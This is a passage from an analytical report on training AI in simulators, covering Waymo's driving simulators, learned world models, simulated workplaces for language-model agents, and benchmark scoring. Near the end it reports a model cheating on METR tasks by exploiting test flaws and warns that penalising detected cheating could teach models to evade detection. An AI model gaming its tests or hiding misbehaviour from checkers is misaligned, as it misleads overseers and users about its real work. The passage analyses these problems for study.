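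This is a fair challenge to Levine, since varied simulated data helped more than a small amount of real data. But the simulation-trained model had eight times as many demonstrations, and both models started from GR00T N1.7, an existing robot model, so they didn't learn only from the demonstrations. The best model in *AffordSim*, Pi 0.5, had a similar advantage, because Levine's company pre-trains it on data from real robots.

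Mixing simulated and real data usually helps. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that adding simulated data improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%. In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025), a gripper that moved objects between its fingers succeeded 93.3% of the time when trained on both kinds of data and 73.3% of the time when trained on real data alone. Adding real demonstrations beyond 200 brought no further improvement.

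These results fit Levine's claim that simulation is a useful supplement, but they don't test his prediction that it becomes less useful as models grow. Testing that would require training models of increasing size on the same mixture and seeing whether the benefit of the simulated data shrinks.

One reader of Levine's essay objected that real data is obviously the best kind, and that the interesting question is how much of it a robot needs. For a single task, the answer may be a few minutes of recordings or a couple of hundred demonstrations. Recordings of a robot's motors are especially useful because they improve the simulator for everything the robot does. Recordings of objects are less reusable, since learning how a drawer slides doesn't teach a robot how dough behaves. A general robot would encounter thousands of such things, so even a little data about each would add up to a lot. Levine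 expects robots to collect much of it themselves. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that once robots are useful enough for people to put them to work, they can learn from the experience they gain on the job.

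## Waymo: a simulator built from recorded driving

Levine expects robots to gather their own training data while they work, as driverless taxis already do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, records what its cars encounter on the road and builds simulated traffic from the recordings. By August 2021, its software had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and over 20 billion in simulation, according to Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021).

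The simulated distance is about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime, but Lee, writing in Understanding AI, didn't think it had made the software a superhuman driver. Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers do, but they had trouble with unusual traffic patterns and with directions from police officers and firefighters. Waymo also kept its driverless taxis off freeways. Lee's explanation is that an accurate simulation needs a lot of real-world data, so simulation can't replace collecting it.

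### Physics as the rules of a game

Lee was answering Isaac King, a reader who had objected to an earlier article. In a comment at Understanding AI, King compares the laws of physics to the rules of chess. A chess position offers about 35 moves, while the universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles, so the real world is a far larger game. King thinks this matters less than it seems, because chess is already far too large to search completely and programs win by ignoring most of the possible moves. He also sees little problem in hidden information, because a planner can give each possible enemy move a probability and choose the action with the best expected result. He therefore regards geopolitics as a more complicated board game.

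One of Lee's counterexamples is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. To simulate it, China would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, which weapons Taiwan's allies have kept secret, how good morale is on both sides, and whether the American public would support intervention. No AI could work these facts out from first principles, and China can't stage practice invasions to collect data.

An invented example shows how far King's method gets without such facts. A landing succeeds 90% of the time on an undefended beach and 30% of the time on a defended one, and the defender has guns for only one of two beaches. If p is the probability that the guns are in the north, the attacker's chances are:

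north: 0.9 − 0.6p

south: 0.3 + 0.6p

An AI could learn both formulas by practicing against a copy of itself. It could also learn that a clever defender will place the guns by tossing a coin, which makes p one half and gives the attacker a 60% chance on either beach. Knowing where the guns are would raise that chance by 30 points, to 90%, but the AI can't learn their location from any amount of self-play.

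Lee's rocket example concerns facts that nobody knows to look for. Engineers can't simulate a rocket atom by atom, so they have to choose what to leave out, and choosing well requires knowing how rockets fail. For instance, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. An engineer who has thought of this can simulate it, but she can also design the tank to prevent it. If she hasn't thought of it, probably neither the design nor the simulator will account for it.

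A commenter, apparently King, replied that builders get new skyscrapers right the first time without watching prototypes collapse, and that an AI could learn from records of past tests. This is a good answer to the claim that every new design needs its own physical trials. But those records are real-world data, and builders have far more experience with steel and wind than anyone has with a new type of rocket. In a later exchange at Understanding AI, a reader who also seems to be King agreed that simulations will still need outside data. He and Lee differed mainly over how much better a superintelligence's simulations would be than ours.

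### From a recording to traffic that reacts

The simplest way to turn real driving into a simulation is to replay it. Engineers can run each new version of the software on the miles Waymo's cars have already driven, as Let's Talk Self-Driving's *The Virtual World Helps Waymo Learn Advanced Real-World Driving Skills* explains. Cyclists and pedestrians move as they did in the recording, so engineers don't have to guess how they behave.

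Replay stops being realistic when the new software drives differently from the recorded car. Suppose the recorded car crossed a junction at 30 miles per hour and the new software slows to 15. On a real road, the driver behind would slow down too. In the replay, he repeats his recorded movements and hits the car in front. Engineers learn nothing useful about the new software from that collision.

The simulator therefore needs road users that react. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) describes a system that creates them using the company's 20 million recorded miles, government crash data and a study of ordinary people's driving. The system also simulates what the sensors would detect, including raindrops on the sensors and glare from a low sun. It can generate a single left turn or a whole taxi ride across San Francisco. Engineers can then vary a scene, for example by changing the number of vehicles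 or their speed, or by adding a motorcycle riding between lanes. The Drive's *Waymo Simulations Let Self-Driving Cars Rack Up 8 Million Virtual Miles* calls this "fuzzing".

Waymo checks its simulations by comparing how often things happen in them and in reality. In its example, a driver follows another car too closely at an intersection. The driver usually brakes in time, but is sometimes distracted and doesn't. As Waymo simulates more variations, the mix of outcomes should approach the mix on real roads. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's chief technology officer, described the same standard in Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (2019). By fidelity he meant how well the simulator behaves and represents the real world, not how good it looks.

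This check works only for events that the cars have encountered often enough. An event that happens once in a million miles will occur about 20 times in 20 million miles, which is enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly a fifth. If it happens once in 100 million miles, there is an 82% chance that it won't occur in 20 million miles. Driving 20 billion simulated miles doesn't help estimate its real frequency, because the simulator's designers determine how often it occurs in simulation.

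Streets also change, and Waymo says it constantly updates the simulator with what its fleet encounters. Its examples of change include the spread of scooters and similar small vehicles, and the outdoor seating that appeared in parking spaces in 2020. Waymo can also simulate places where it has never driven, by loading a map and using data collected elsewhere to estimate how people there behave. That gives engineers a head start in a new city, but they can't check the estimate until they have data from its streets.

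### What Waymo's cars can do now

By October 2026 Waymo operated in 15 metropolitan areas and provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities:

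| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while average human drivers would be expected to have about 58 over the same distance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal government, and other researchers can download the data. It also adjusted the human figures to account for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

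The comparison is with the average driver, which includes people who were drunk or half asleep. It also leaves out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars in these data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Even so, for safety on city streets, Lee's statement that the software had not become superhuman is much harder to defend now than when he made it.

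His doubts about freeways have held up better. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. It paused them the following May because several cars had driven into sections closed for construction, and began restoring them in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In June it had also recalled 3,871 taxis over the same problem (Dnistran, *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*).

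On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing repeated incursions into construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

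The police incident is close to what Lee described. He thought such situations were hard because an accurate simulation of an officer directing traffic would have to include the officer's brain, which is far beyond today's computers. That explanation seems too strong here. The police were slowing the traffic so that somebody could clear debris from the road, and Dnistran reports that all the human drivers stayed behind the patrol cars. A designer can put two slow patrol cars into a simulator and deduct points for overtaking them without simulating anybody's brain, provided she knows that police officers do this.

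The construction zones don't fit the rocket example either, because Waymo had known about that problem since May at the latest. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, writes that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from driving into the zones. The news reports don't establish whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and chose the wrong route, and a better simulator would help with only some of the possible causes.

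### Real miles or simulated miles?

Waymo has given different accounts of which kind of practice matters most. An article in The Drive that gives simulated mileage for 2016 reports Waymo's claim that most of its software improvements were by then coming from simulation. In *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), which announced freeway rides, Waymo instead credited real-world performance and millions of miles on freeways with employees and guests. This testing took more than a year, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025).

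Simulation contributed to the freeway service. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo used the same software and sensors as on city streets, and added tests in simulation and on closed courses for freeway conditions. But none of these accounts shows how much simulation contributed. Measuring that would require comparing how well two versions of the software drive, one trained with simulation and one without.

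The record supports the more limited conclusion that Waymo used simulation to get more practice out of each recorded mile and relied on real driving to decide when the cars were ready. Real driving wasn't sufficient either, because the cars had trouble with construction zones despite millions of miles on freeways.

### Simulators that learn from video

In the discussion at Understanding AI, the reader who seems to be King says he meant a neural network that learns to predict the results of all sorts of experiments, not a simulation with the laws of physics programmed by hand. A *learned simulator*, or world model, applies much the same idea to recordings.

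1. Take a recording, and if possible the actions that somebody took during it, such as turning a steering wheel.
2. Show the model the frames up to some moment and the next action, and have it predict the next frame.
3. Compare the prediction with the real frame, and adjust the model to reduce the error.

Once the model is trained, an agent can use it as an environment. The agent chooses an action, the model generates the next frame, and that frame becomes part of the model's next input. Nobody has to program how a cyclist moves or how a wet road reflects headlights.

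Because each frame depends on earlier generated ones, mistakes can persist and build up. Suppose each frame has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a lasting mistake, such as a parked car disappearing. At 24 frames per second, the simulation has a 79% chance of running for ten seconds without such a mistake, but only a 24% chance of running for a minute without one.

DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates worlds from a written description at 24 frames per second, and a person or an agent can move around in them. DeepMind said the worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and the model could retain details for up to about a minute after they went out of view. DeepMind also acknowledged that agents could perform only a limited range of actions, that interactions between several agents were hard to model, and that Genie 3 couldn't reproduce real places with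 perfect accuracy.

Waymo adapted Genie 3 for driving. According to Waymo (2026), the model had already been trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and Waymo trained it further to generate the output of its own sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can control the resulting Waymo World Model by describing a scene in words, rearranging the roads and other road users, or changing how the car drives. By changing how the car drives, they can see what might have happened on a recorded trip if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way.

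Older methods that reconstruct a scene from camera footage break down if the car strays too far from its original route, because the cameras never recorded what it would see there. The Waymo World Model generates plausible versions of the missing parts. It can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected. Long scenes are harder to keep stable and take more computation, although Waymo says a more efficient version can handle longer ones.

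The model is attractive mainly because it can produce events that Waymo's fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street with floating furniture, and an elephant. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews (2026) that the road data a company collects limits traditional driving simulators, but the new model can go beyond that data.

This weakens one part of Lee's argument, because the data for a simulator don't have to come from the task itself. Videos that people made for other reasons can show how an elephant walks. In terms of the information limit described earlier, the videos also add facts to the simulator that no designer wrote down. A simulator trained on videos of gardens would probably include hedgehogs even if its designer had never thought of them.

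Lee's requirement for real data still stands, because all those videos are recordings of the real world or of something people made. Waymo's announcement also shows selected examples and gives no measurements of their accuracy. Waymo usually checks accuracy by comparing outcomes in simulation with outcomes on the road, but it can't do this for an event its cars have never encountered. A simulated elephant may look completely convincing and still react to a car as no real elephant would, and Dolgov cared about the fidelity of such reactions.

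### Agents that practise inside a learned simulator

An agent can also do most of its trial and error inside a learned simulator. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested this with an agent called Dreamer 4. They first trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. The agent began by imitating the players and then improved through reinforcement learning inside the world model, without ever practising in the game itself.

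The hardest test was to find a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do this after learning only from recordings. It found a diamond in 0.7% of attempts, and in 29% it made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds. A policy that made random moves would practically never find a diamond.

The team also found that the world model needed records of the players' actions for only a small part of the footage and could learn most of the rest from video alone. This matters because there is far more video than there are records of what people did with the controls. But Dreamer 4 was tested in the same game that the recordings came from, so it had to cope only with errors in its world model, not with a new environment.

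DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) is an agent that follows instructions in 3D games and uses the Gemini language model to reason about what to do. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing commercial games. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as the previous version. It could also follow instructions in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated.

After this initial training, SIMA 2 could practise without further human demonstrations. Gemini proposed tasks and estimated how well the agent had done, and the agent trained on its own attempts. DeepMind used the same procedure in worlds generated by Genie 3, so learned models supplied both the environments and the goals. This removes much of the work of writing a task generator by hand, but an error in Gemini's scoring becomes part of the goal specification, and the agent can learn to exploit it as Sims's creatures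 exploited his score for walking.

### Actions that the recordings seldom show

A recording contains only the actions that somebody took, so a learned simulator can be wrong even about a situation that occurs many times in its recordings.

Suppose a company collects 1,000 dashcam recordings of people driving through fog, and in 100 of them a pedestrian is crossing ahead. The pedestrian isn't visible in the footage, but in 90 of those 100 cases the driver notices the pedestrian and brakes. No driver brakes in the other 900 recordings. That leaves 910 recordings in which the driver didn't brake, and a pedestrian was crossing in only 10 of them.

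A model that learns from these recordings will predict that a pedestrian appears about 1% of the time when the car doesn't brake, but for a policy that never brakes in fog, the real figure is 10%. The recorded drivers kept going because they could see that the road was clear, but the model learns only that roads tend to be clear when drivers keep going. More recordings of the same kind would not correct this error. An agent that trains in this simulator will learn that not braking makes pedestrians less likely to appear.

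This problem should be smaller in Waymo's recordings, because the software that chose the actions had only the sensor data that Waymo recorded. For videos of human drivers, the usual remedy is to try the action and see what happens, but this is dangerous in situations such as driving near pedestrians in fog.

Reinforcement learning makes such errors more serious. If an error makes some rarely tried manoeuvre look safe and fast, training will favour it, as it favoured the twitching of Sims's swimmers. The agent then practises more and more in the part of the simulator supported by the least evidence.

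Overtaking the police during a deliberate slowdown is one such action. Hardly any drivers do it, so a model trained on ordinary traffic has little evidence about how the officers would respond. In the footage Potter describes, an officer swerved in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down. Waymo can now add that response to its simulator because one of its cars tried the manoeuvre on a real freeway.

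## Language models: human text and simulated workplaces

Waymo's learned simulator took facts from videos that people had made for other purposes. Language models do the same with writing, on a far larger scale. The most general AI systems of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, first learned to predict human-written text and then practised in simulated environments.

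*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), by a co-creator of AlphaZero and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes how programs trained in simulators matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker and StarCraft, but never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. In their account, models that imitated human text became much more general because the text contained examples of a huge variety of tasks, and researchers largely set reinforcement learning aside.

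### What text adds

A language model's score in this first stage depends only on how much probability it gave to each word that came next. If it gave the word a probability of p, the penalty is log₂(1/p) bits. In the sentence "A hedgehog was asleep in the long grass, so she steered the mower around it," a model that has learned nothing about hedgehogs or gardeners might split its probability evenly between "around" and "over", for a penalty of 1 bit. A model that has learned that mowers kill hedgehogs, and that most people would rather not kill one, might give "around" a probability of 0.95, which reduces the penalty to about 0.07 bits.

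Knowing about hedgehogs didn't improve the simulated lawn mower's score, because the score counted squares. A language model's score improves when the model knows facts about the world and about what people want. Premise 2 of the argument about simulations is that training has no tendency to produce abilities that don't affect the score. This rules out far fewer abilities when the training cases are a large part of everything people have written. Premise 3, that any specification people can write leaves out much of the real world, still holds. But millions of people unintentionally wrote the language model's specification, and they left out much less than one designer would.

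Text also contains many kinds of goals, in recipes, complaints, repair manuals and crime novels. A model that has learned from them can follow written instructions it has never seen. A productive desire, in Jebari and Lundborg's terms, would need this ability.

The information limit still applies to text, since no book gives the position of a particular customer's pond and few describe how a wheel grips carpet like hers. Models trained on text also learn its writers' mistakes. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and that people moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

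Engineers got a general system by taking facts and goals from outside the simulator, roughly as the sceptics said they would have to, so none of this shows that simulation alone could have been enough.

### Agency by imitation

In a 2020 online discussion of Jebari and Lundborg's paper, one commenter objected that their account leaves out imitation. GPT-3 learned to predict text that agents had produced, so it might pick up agency because agency helps with the predictions. For instance, working out which moves would win helps to predict a strong chess player's next move, and knowing what a customer wants helps to predict her next email. A model could acquire the means of pursuing goals in this way, although the only goal its designers specified was prediction.

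Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the human writers were an outside influence, so general agency still didn't arise spontaneously. The commenter complained that Jebari and Lundborg would call such a system an Iron Ore AI, their imaginary machine with hidden general agency, and that people could identify one only by trying it.

A model can predict agents without being one. If it can continue a burglar's diary as well as a detective's, it has no settled preference between stealing and catching thieves. A second stage of training rewards behaviours that complete tasks, selecting from those the model can already imitate.

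### A simulated company

This second stage is reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments. Some are code repositories. In the SWE-bench test, as OpenAI describes it, an agent receives a software project and a problem report, and must change the code to fix the problem. Others are copies of websites, or the internal systems of an invented company.

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment of the last kind. The agent works in customer support at Corecraft, a fictional online shop for computer parts. The task below is invented but follows the paper's design.

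1. *Starting state.* The program starts a fresh copy of the company, with more than 2,500 linked records of 14 types, including customers, orders, stock levels and warranty rules. One order, for $1,240, pairs a graphics card that needs a 750-watt power supply with a 550-watt one that cost $60.
2. *Instruction.* "Check whether the parts in this order work together, fix any problem as cheaply as you can, and write to the customer with the new total."
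3. *Tools.* The agent has 23, among them an order search, a product search and a compatibility check. It looks up the order, finds that the power supply is too weak, and searches for a replacement. The search returns at most ten products at a time. The cheapest suitable one, at $95, is the twelfth, so the agent finds it only if it asks for more results.
4. *Automatic checker.* Another language model compares the agent's final reply with a list of criteria that an expert wrote. The reply should identify the power supply as the problem, recommend one of at least 750 watts, choose the cheapest, give the new total of $1,275 and tell the customer what to do next. The reward is the fraction of criteria met, so an agent that overlooks the cheapest part and therefore gets the total wrong earns 0.6.
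5. *Update.* The agent attempts the task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the company. Training makes the actions in attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and those in attempts that scored below it less likely.

The limit on search results comes from the real environment. Mehta and colleagues report that when GPT-5.2 was asked for all of a product's November orders, its search returned exactly ten, the earliest from the 18th, and it treated the list as complete.

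In the published results, an agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, which is much harder than earning a good average reward. If an agent meets each of five criteria 80% of the time, independently, its average reward is 0.8 but it passes only 33% of tasks. In early 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 30.8% of tasks.

### Who builds these environments

The company Surge AI built Corecraft. Experts in the work wrote the tasks and criteria, and other staff filled in the records. Mehta and colleagues don't report what this cost. The experiment used 1,150 tasks, which cover one department of one shop. If each task and its criteria took an expert a day to write, the full set would take one person about five years.

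According to *WorkGenesis* (2026), a believable workplace needs documents that refer to one another, a coherent business behind them and a defensible standard for the finished work. Producing these one case at a time takes "sustained, costly professional effort", so the paper generates the workplaces automatically. A 35-billion-parameter model trained this way reportedly beat others of similar size on three tests of occupational tasks, and also beat a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

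*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the software with a language model, which makes up a plausible reply whenever the agent calls a tool. Open models trained on simulated interactions did better than GPT-4o on τ²-Bench, a test of customer service. This method avoids the work of building the software, but any mistake the simulating model makes about how shops or databases behave becomes part of the environment.

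### Does the training carry over?

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, once through 1,000 Corecraft tasks. On 150 other tasks from the same company, its pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Those tasks came from a random split, so this result concerns only the generalisation gap. The team then tried the model on benchmarks that other people had built:

| Test | Before | After |
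|---|---|---|
| Simple calls to software functions | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service in a different shop (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks across 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result matters most for the argument, because its 108 tasks include managing servers and marking students' assignments, which are not part of the work in Corecraft. The number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. The model also took more steps per task, 33 instead of 28, which Mehta and colleagues take as a sign of more thorough work. It still did not solve any monitoring task, or any task in the note-taking program Notion, in all three runs.

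They credit the environment's quality, diversity and realism. The experiment can't establish that, because they didn't train the same model in a cruder environment for comparison. They also work for the company that built the environment they used.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test with much smaller models. They trained a model in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

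| Training environment | Same environment | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items, as in Minecraft) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environments it trained on and 3.4 points in others. Transfer was greatest between environments that needed the same skill. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, because the model learned to pick out the key details to search for instead of pasting the whole request into the search box.

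The loss from training on BabyAI also has a specific cause. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on this list. Its score in WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The agent had come to rely on a convenience of its training environment, much as Thompson's circuit relied on the peculiarities of one chip.

Training in more environments helped, but not always. A model trained in all five, either together or one after another, did well in all of them and forgot little. But when WebShop was left out of training, adding BabyAI still hurt performance on it. Adding an environment with an unusual convenience can therefore undo some of what a model learned in another.

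In Corecraft, the gains on the four outside tests were about 18% to 65% as large as the gain on Corecraft's own tasks, compared with about 8% for Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model and the more realistic tasks may both have contributed. Toolathlon and Corecraft are also more alike than a shop and a grid world, since both consist of calling software tools. Finding out which of these factors mattered would require varying them one at a time.

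### Customers who are too easy to please

Office work involves people, and most environments simulate them with language models. If simulated customers always give their order number in the first message, an agent trained with them gains nothing from learning to ask for it, and may guess the number when a real customer leaves it out.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same customer-service tasks. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users, which the paper calls an "easy mode". Simulated users also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people expressed dissatisfaction when it was warranted. The automatic reward did not predict how good people thought the service was. The goal is therefore a problem as well as the environment, because an agent trained on such a reward could keep improving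 its score without serving anyone better.

In a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, more than GLM 4.6's whole gain on τ²-Bench Retail. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an agent could do well in tests and still serve some groups of customers badly.

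### Unfamiliar games

A test of general intelligence should put an agent in environments it hasn't practised in. The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 small games for this purpose and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and accepts a few keys or clicks. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, so knowledge from text is of little direct use.

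Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. It paid each tester $115 for a session of about nine games, so testing 135 games would cost about $17,000 before bonuses. That excludes the cost of the in-house studio that designed and programmed the games.

The score for each level is the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the agent takes, squared. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so an agent that solved just the first level of every such game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%.

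When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In the following months, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. The latter figure is quoted by Strands Agents, whose developers promote a rival way of running the benchmark. In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

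Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it with two *harnesses*. A harness is the program that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls what the model can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories.

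OpenAI had drawn attention to the difference in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Memory mattered just as much for AdA, the agent in the second version of XLand.

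This report counts a harness as part of the environment because it determines what the agent can observe. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) follows the same rule, under which changing the description, observations or actions produces a different environment even if the underlying task stays the same. Astra's two scores therefore come from two environments, and only the lower one is comparable with the earlier results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects news reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like rise, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, is still very large.

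These results strongly suggest that trained agents can do more than repeat what they practised. With the fuller memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote itself compact notes on the rules of each game and used them to plan. A general agent needs this kind of ability to learn in an unfamiliar environment.

How Astra acquired the ability is less clear. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could generate many similar games and train on them. The foundation thinks something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't include it. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones to guard against this. Special preparation for the public games doesn't reliably carry over. One hand-built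 harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

According to ARC Prize, the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The games don't advance until the agent moves, and some have an undo button. As in XLand, an agent can safely learn what something does by trying it. Astra also wasn't trained in simulation alone, because it had learned from human text first.

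### When the score is wrong

Most useful work lacks the clear winning condition that the games have. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, shows how hard it is to score even computer programs correctly, although a machine can test them. It examines SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks taken from real projects. In February, OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace an older benchmark that it considered contaminated (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026).

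An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and five experienced engineers reviewed it separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. There were four main faults:

- tests that demand details the instructions never mention, and so reject correct solutions
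- instructions that leave out something the tests require
- tests that check too little, and so accept incomplete solutions
- instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour

The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10% of the tasks are both broken and passed. Some of those passes may be good work that happened to satisfy a bad test. But the website Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

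OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A faulty benchmark misleads its readers, but the same faults do more harm in a training environment. If a test checks only half of what the instructions ask for, a policy that does half the work earns full reward, and it has an advantage whenever that takes less effort. Training then rewards passing the test as much as doing the job, just as training in CoinRun rewarded going to the right-hand end of the level as much as going to the coin.

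A capable model may also look for ways to pass that its designers never intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their *time horizon*: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. By cheating it means exploiting flaws in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

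| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Estimates based on the same behaviour differ by a factor of more than 20 only because the goal was specified differently. Sims's towers exploited his score in the same way, but he could detect the exploit by watching them fall over.

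METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. It would worry more if a later model appeared to behave much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Training can cause this. If a checker catches nine kinds of cheating out of ten and penalises them, the tenth still earns full reward. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the post, though it says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

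### What should come next?

Silver and Sutton think that human text is running out as a source of progress. They argue that a model that imitates people can become competent but can't discover what people don't know. They cite AlphaProof as an example of the alternative. This DeepMind program started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. According to Physics World, Silver said at a 2025 conference that giving a machine existing human knowledge doesn't answer the question of how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

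They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, over months or years, instead of from short separate tasks. They also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions rather than from an expert's opinion in advance. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would depend on how the cake tasted to the person who ate it, not on whether an expert thought the recipe looked good. An agent asked to improve a user's fitness might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, and adjust the combination when she says she isn't satisfied.

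This would continuously bring real-world information into training, which addresses the objection about missing facts. It addresses the objection about goals less well, because heart rate and step count are still scores that somebody chose. An agent could raise the step count by persuading its user to carry her phone on a bumpy bus. Silver and Sutton rely on the user's complaints to correct such mistakes, but she can complain only about the mistakes she notices.

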